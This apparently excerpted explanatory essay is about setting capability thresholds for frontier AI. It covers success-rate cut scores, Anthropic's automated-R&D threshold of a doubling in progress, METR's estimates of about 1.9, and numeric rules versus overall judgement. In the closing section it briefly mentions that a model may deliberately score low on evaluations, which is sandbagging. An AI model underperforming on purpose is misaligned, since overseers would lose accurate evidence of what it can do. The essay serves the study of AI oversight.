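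Suppose a model succeeds in 95%, 70%, 30%, 12% and 4% of attempts at difficulties 1 to 5. If we draw straight lines between these points, the model's level is 4.25 when the required success rate is 10%, but only 2.5 when it is 50%. The choice of required success rate matters as much here as the choice of response probability does in the Bookmark method.

A cut score of 10% makes sense if an attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. It would be far too low for an advertisement, since nobody would hire an expert who failed nine times out of ten. Testing against it also requires many runs. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 12% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row, so testers who stopped there could miss the capability.

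Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. Another model with success rates of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 4% would also be at level 4.25, although it is much less reliable on the easier tasks. To determine which level is dangerous, Irregular relies on an analysis, separate from this method, of which combinations of skills would make a particular attack possible.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

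Anthropic originally specified its tests in advance and left a safety buffer before each threshold, like the gap between 63 and 69 in the chemistry example. In October 2024, it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. It also stopped specifying the size of the buffer, because it didn't think the science was mature enough to justify a particular number.

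The new approach didn't remove the uncertainty. In its February announcement of the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution in these unclear cases, which is what the cost rule recommends when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary safeguard.

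Anthropic's threshold for automated research does include a number, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such a doubling, automation plausibly accounts for much of it, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model can also meet the threshold by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

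In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report added that an overall factor of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR read both versions and in November published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The table combines the assessment's figures as given in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

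| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Implied by Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 |

An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but the error is many times larger than the 0.03 gap. Reporting only "not yet" is like announcing that a candidate failed by a fraction of a mark without giving the margin of error. The estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 also come from capability indexes, so they depend on the assumption that equal steps on such a scale represent equal progress.

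We can roughly apply the cost rule to METR's interval. If we treat the interval's upper half as part of a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor was above 2. If there was then an even chance that the threshold's other conditions also held, the overall probability would be about 20%. That is too low for a rule that requires 50% but enough for one that requires 10%.

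Verbal verdicts also leave open how probable it must be that a threshold has been crossed before action is triggered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Both views are compatible with a 30% probability that they had, which would be enough for a precautionary trigger.

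### Expected instead of observed performance

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

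Relying on expectations helps when safeguards take time to build. Suppose the chemistry laboratory's current model scores 60, which is too low to trigger safeguards, and the laboratory expects its successor to score 69 in three months. If the safeguards also take three months to build, a laboratory that waits for the successor's score would have no safeguards ready for a model with an even chance of being above the cut. Benchmark trends have a similar delay, because new scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it.

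The disadvantage is that forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR also couldn't publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

### Numbers or overall judgement

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that a developer commits to it before knowing whether it will be inconvenient. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects AI companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour it anyway, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to discount the result. He accepts that companies may sometimes need to relax their rules, but thinks the bar for doing so should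 be much higher. A numerical threshold also helps outsiders, since METR could compare 1.97 with 2 and readers could see how close the decision was.

The argument for overall judgement is that no single test covers everything that matters. A fixed cut score can become meaningless when models memorise the questions, and a model may deliberately score low, a possibility the Forum tells developers to check for. Anthropic has had to clarify its own numerical threshold repeatedly and has conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026, for instance, it decided that the threshold wouldn't count as crossed if AI was only offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

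Outsiders can review an overall judgement too, but they have to assess the whole argument. METR did this in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that Anthropic's February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Such reviews are valuable, but they need experts with time and access to private data, and a company can dispute the experts' reasoning more easily than a missed number.

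Because the two errors aren't equally harmful, a developer could make safeguards easier to add than to remove. It could set a numerical trigger in advance and let its staff add safeguards earlier if other evidence worried them, but require an outside reviewer's agreement to remove any safeguards added because of the trigger. The model that scored 64 would get safeguards immediately. If it then answered only 60% of 400 new questions of similar difficulty correctly, the chance that it was above the cut would fall below 1%, and the reviewer would have a good reason to agree to remove them.
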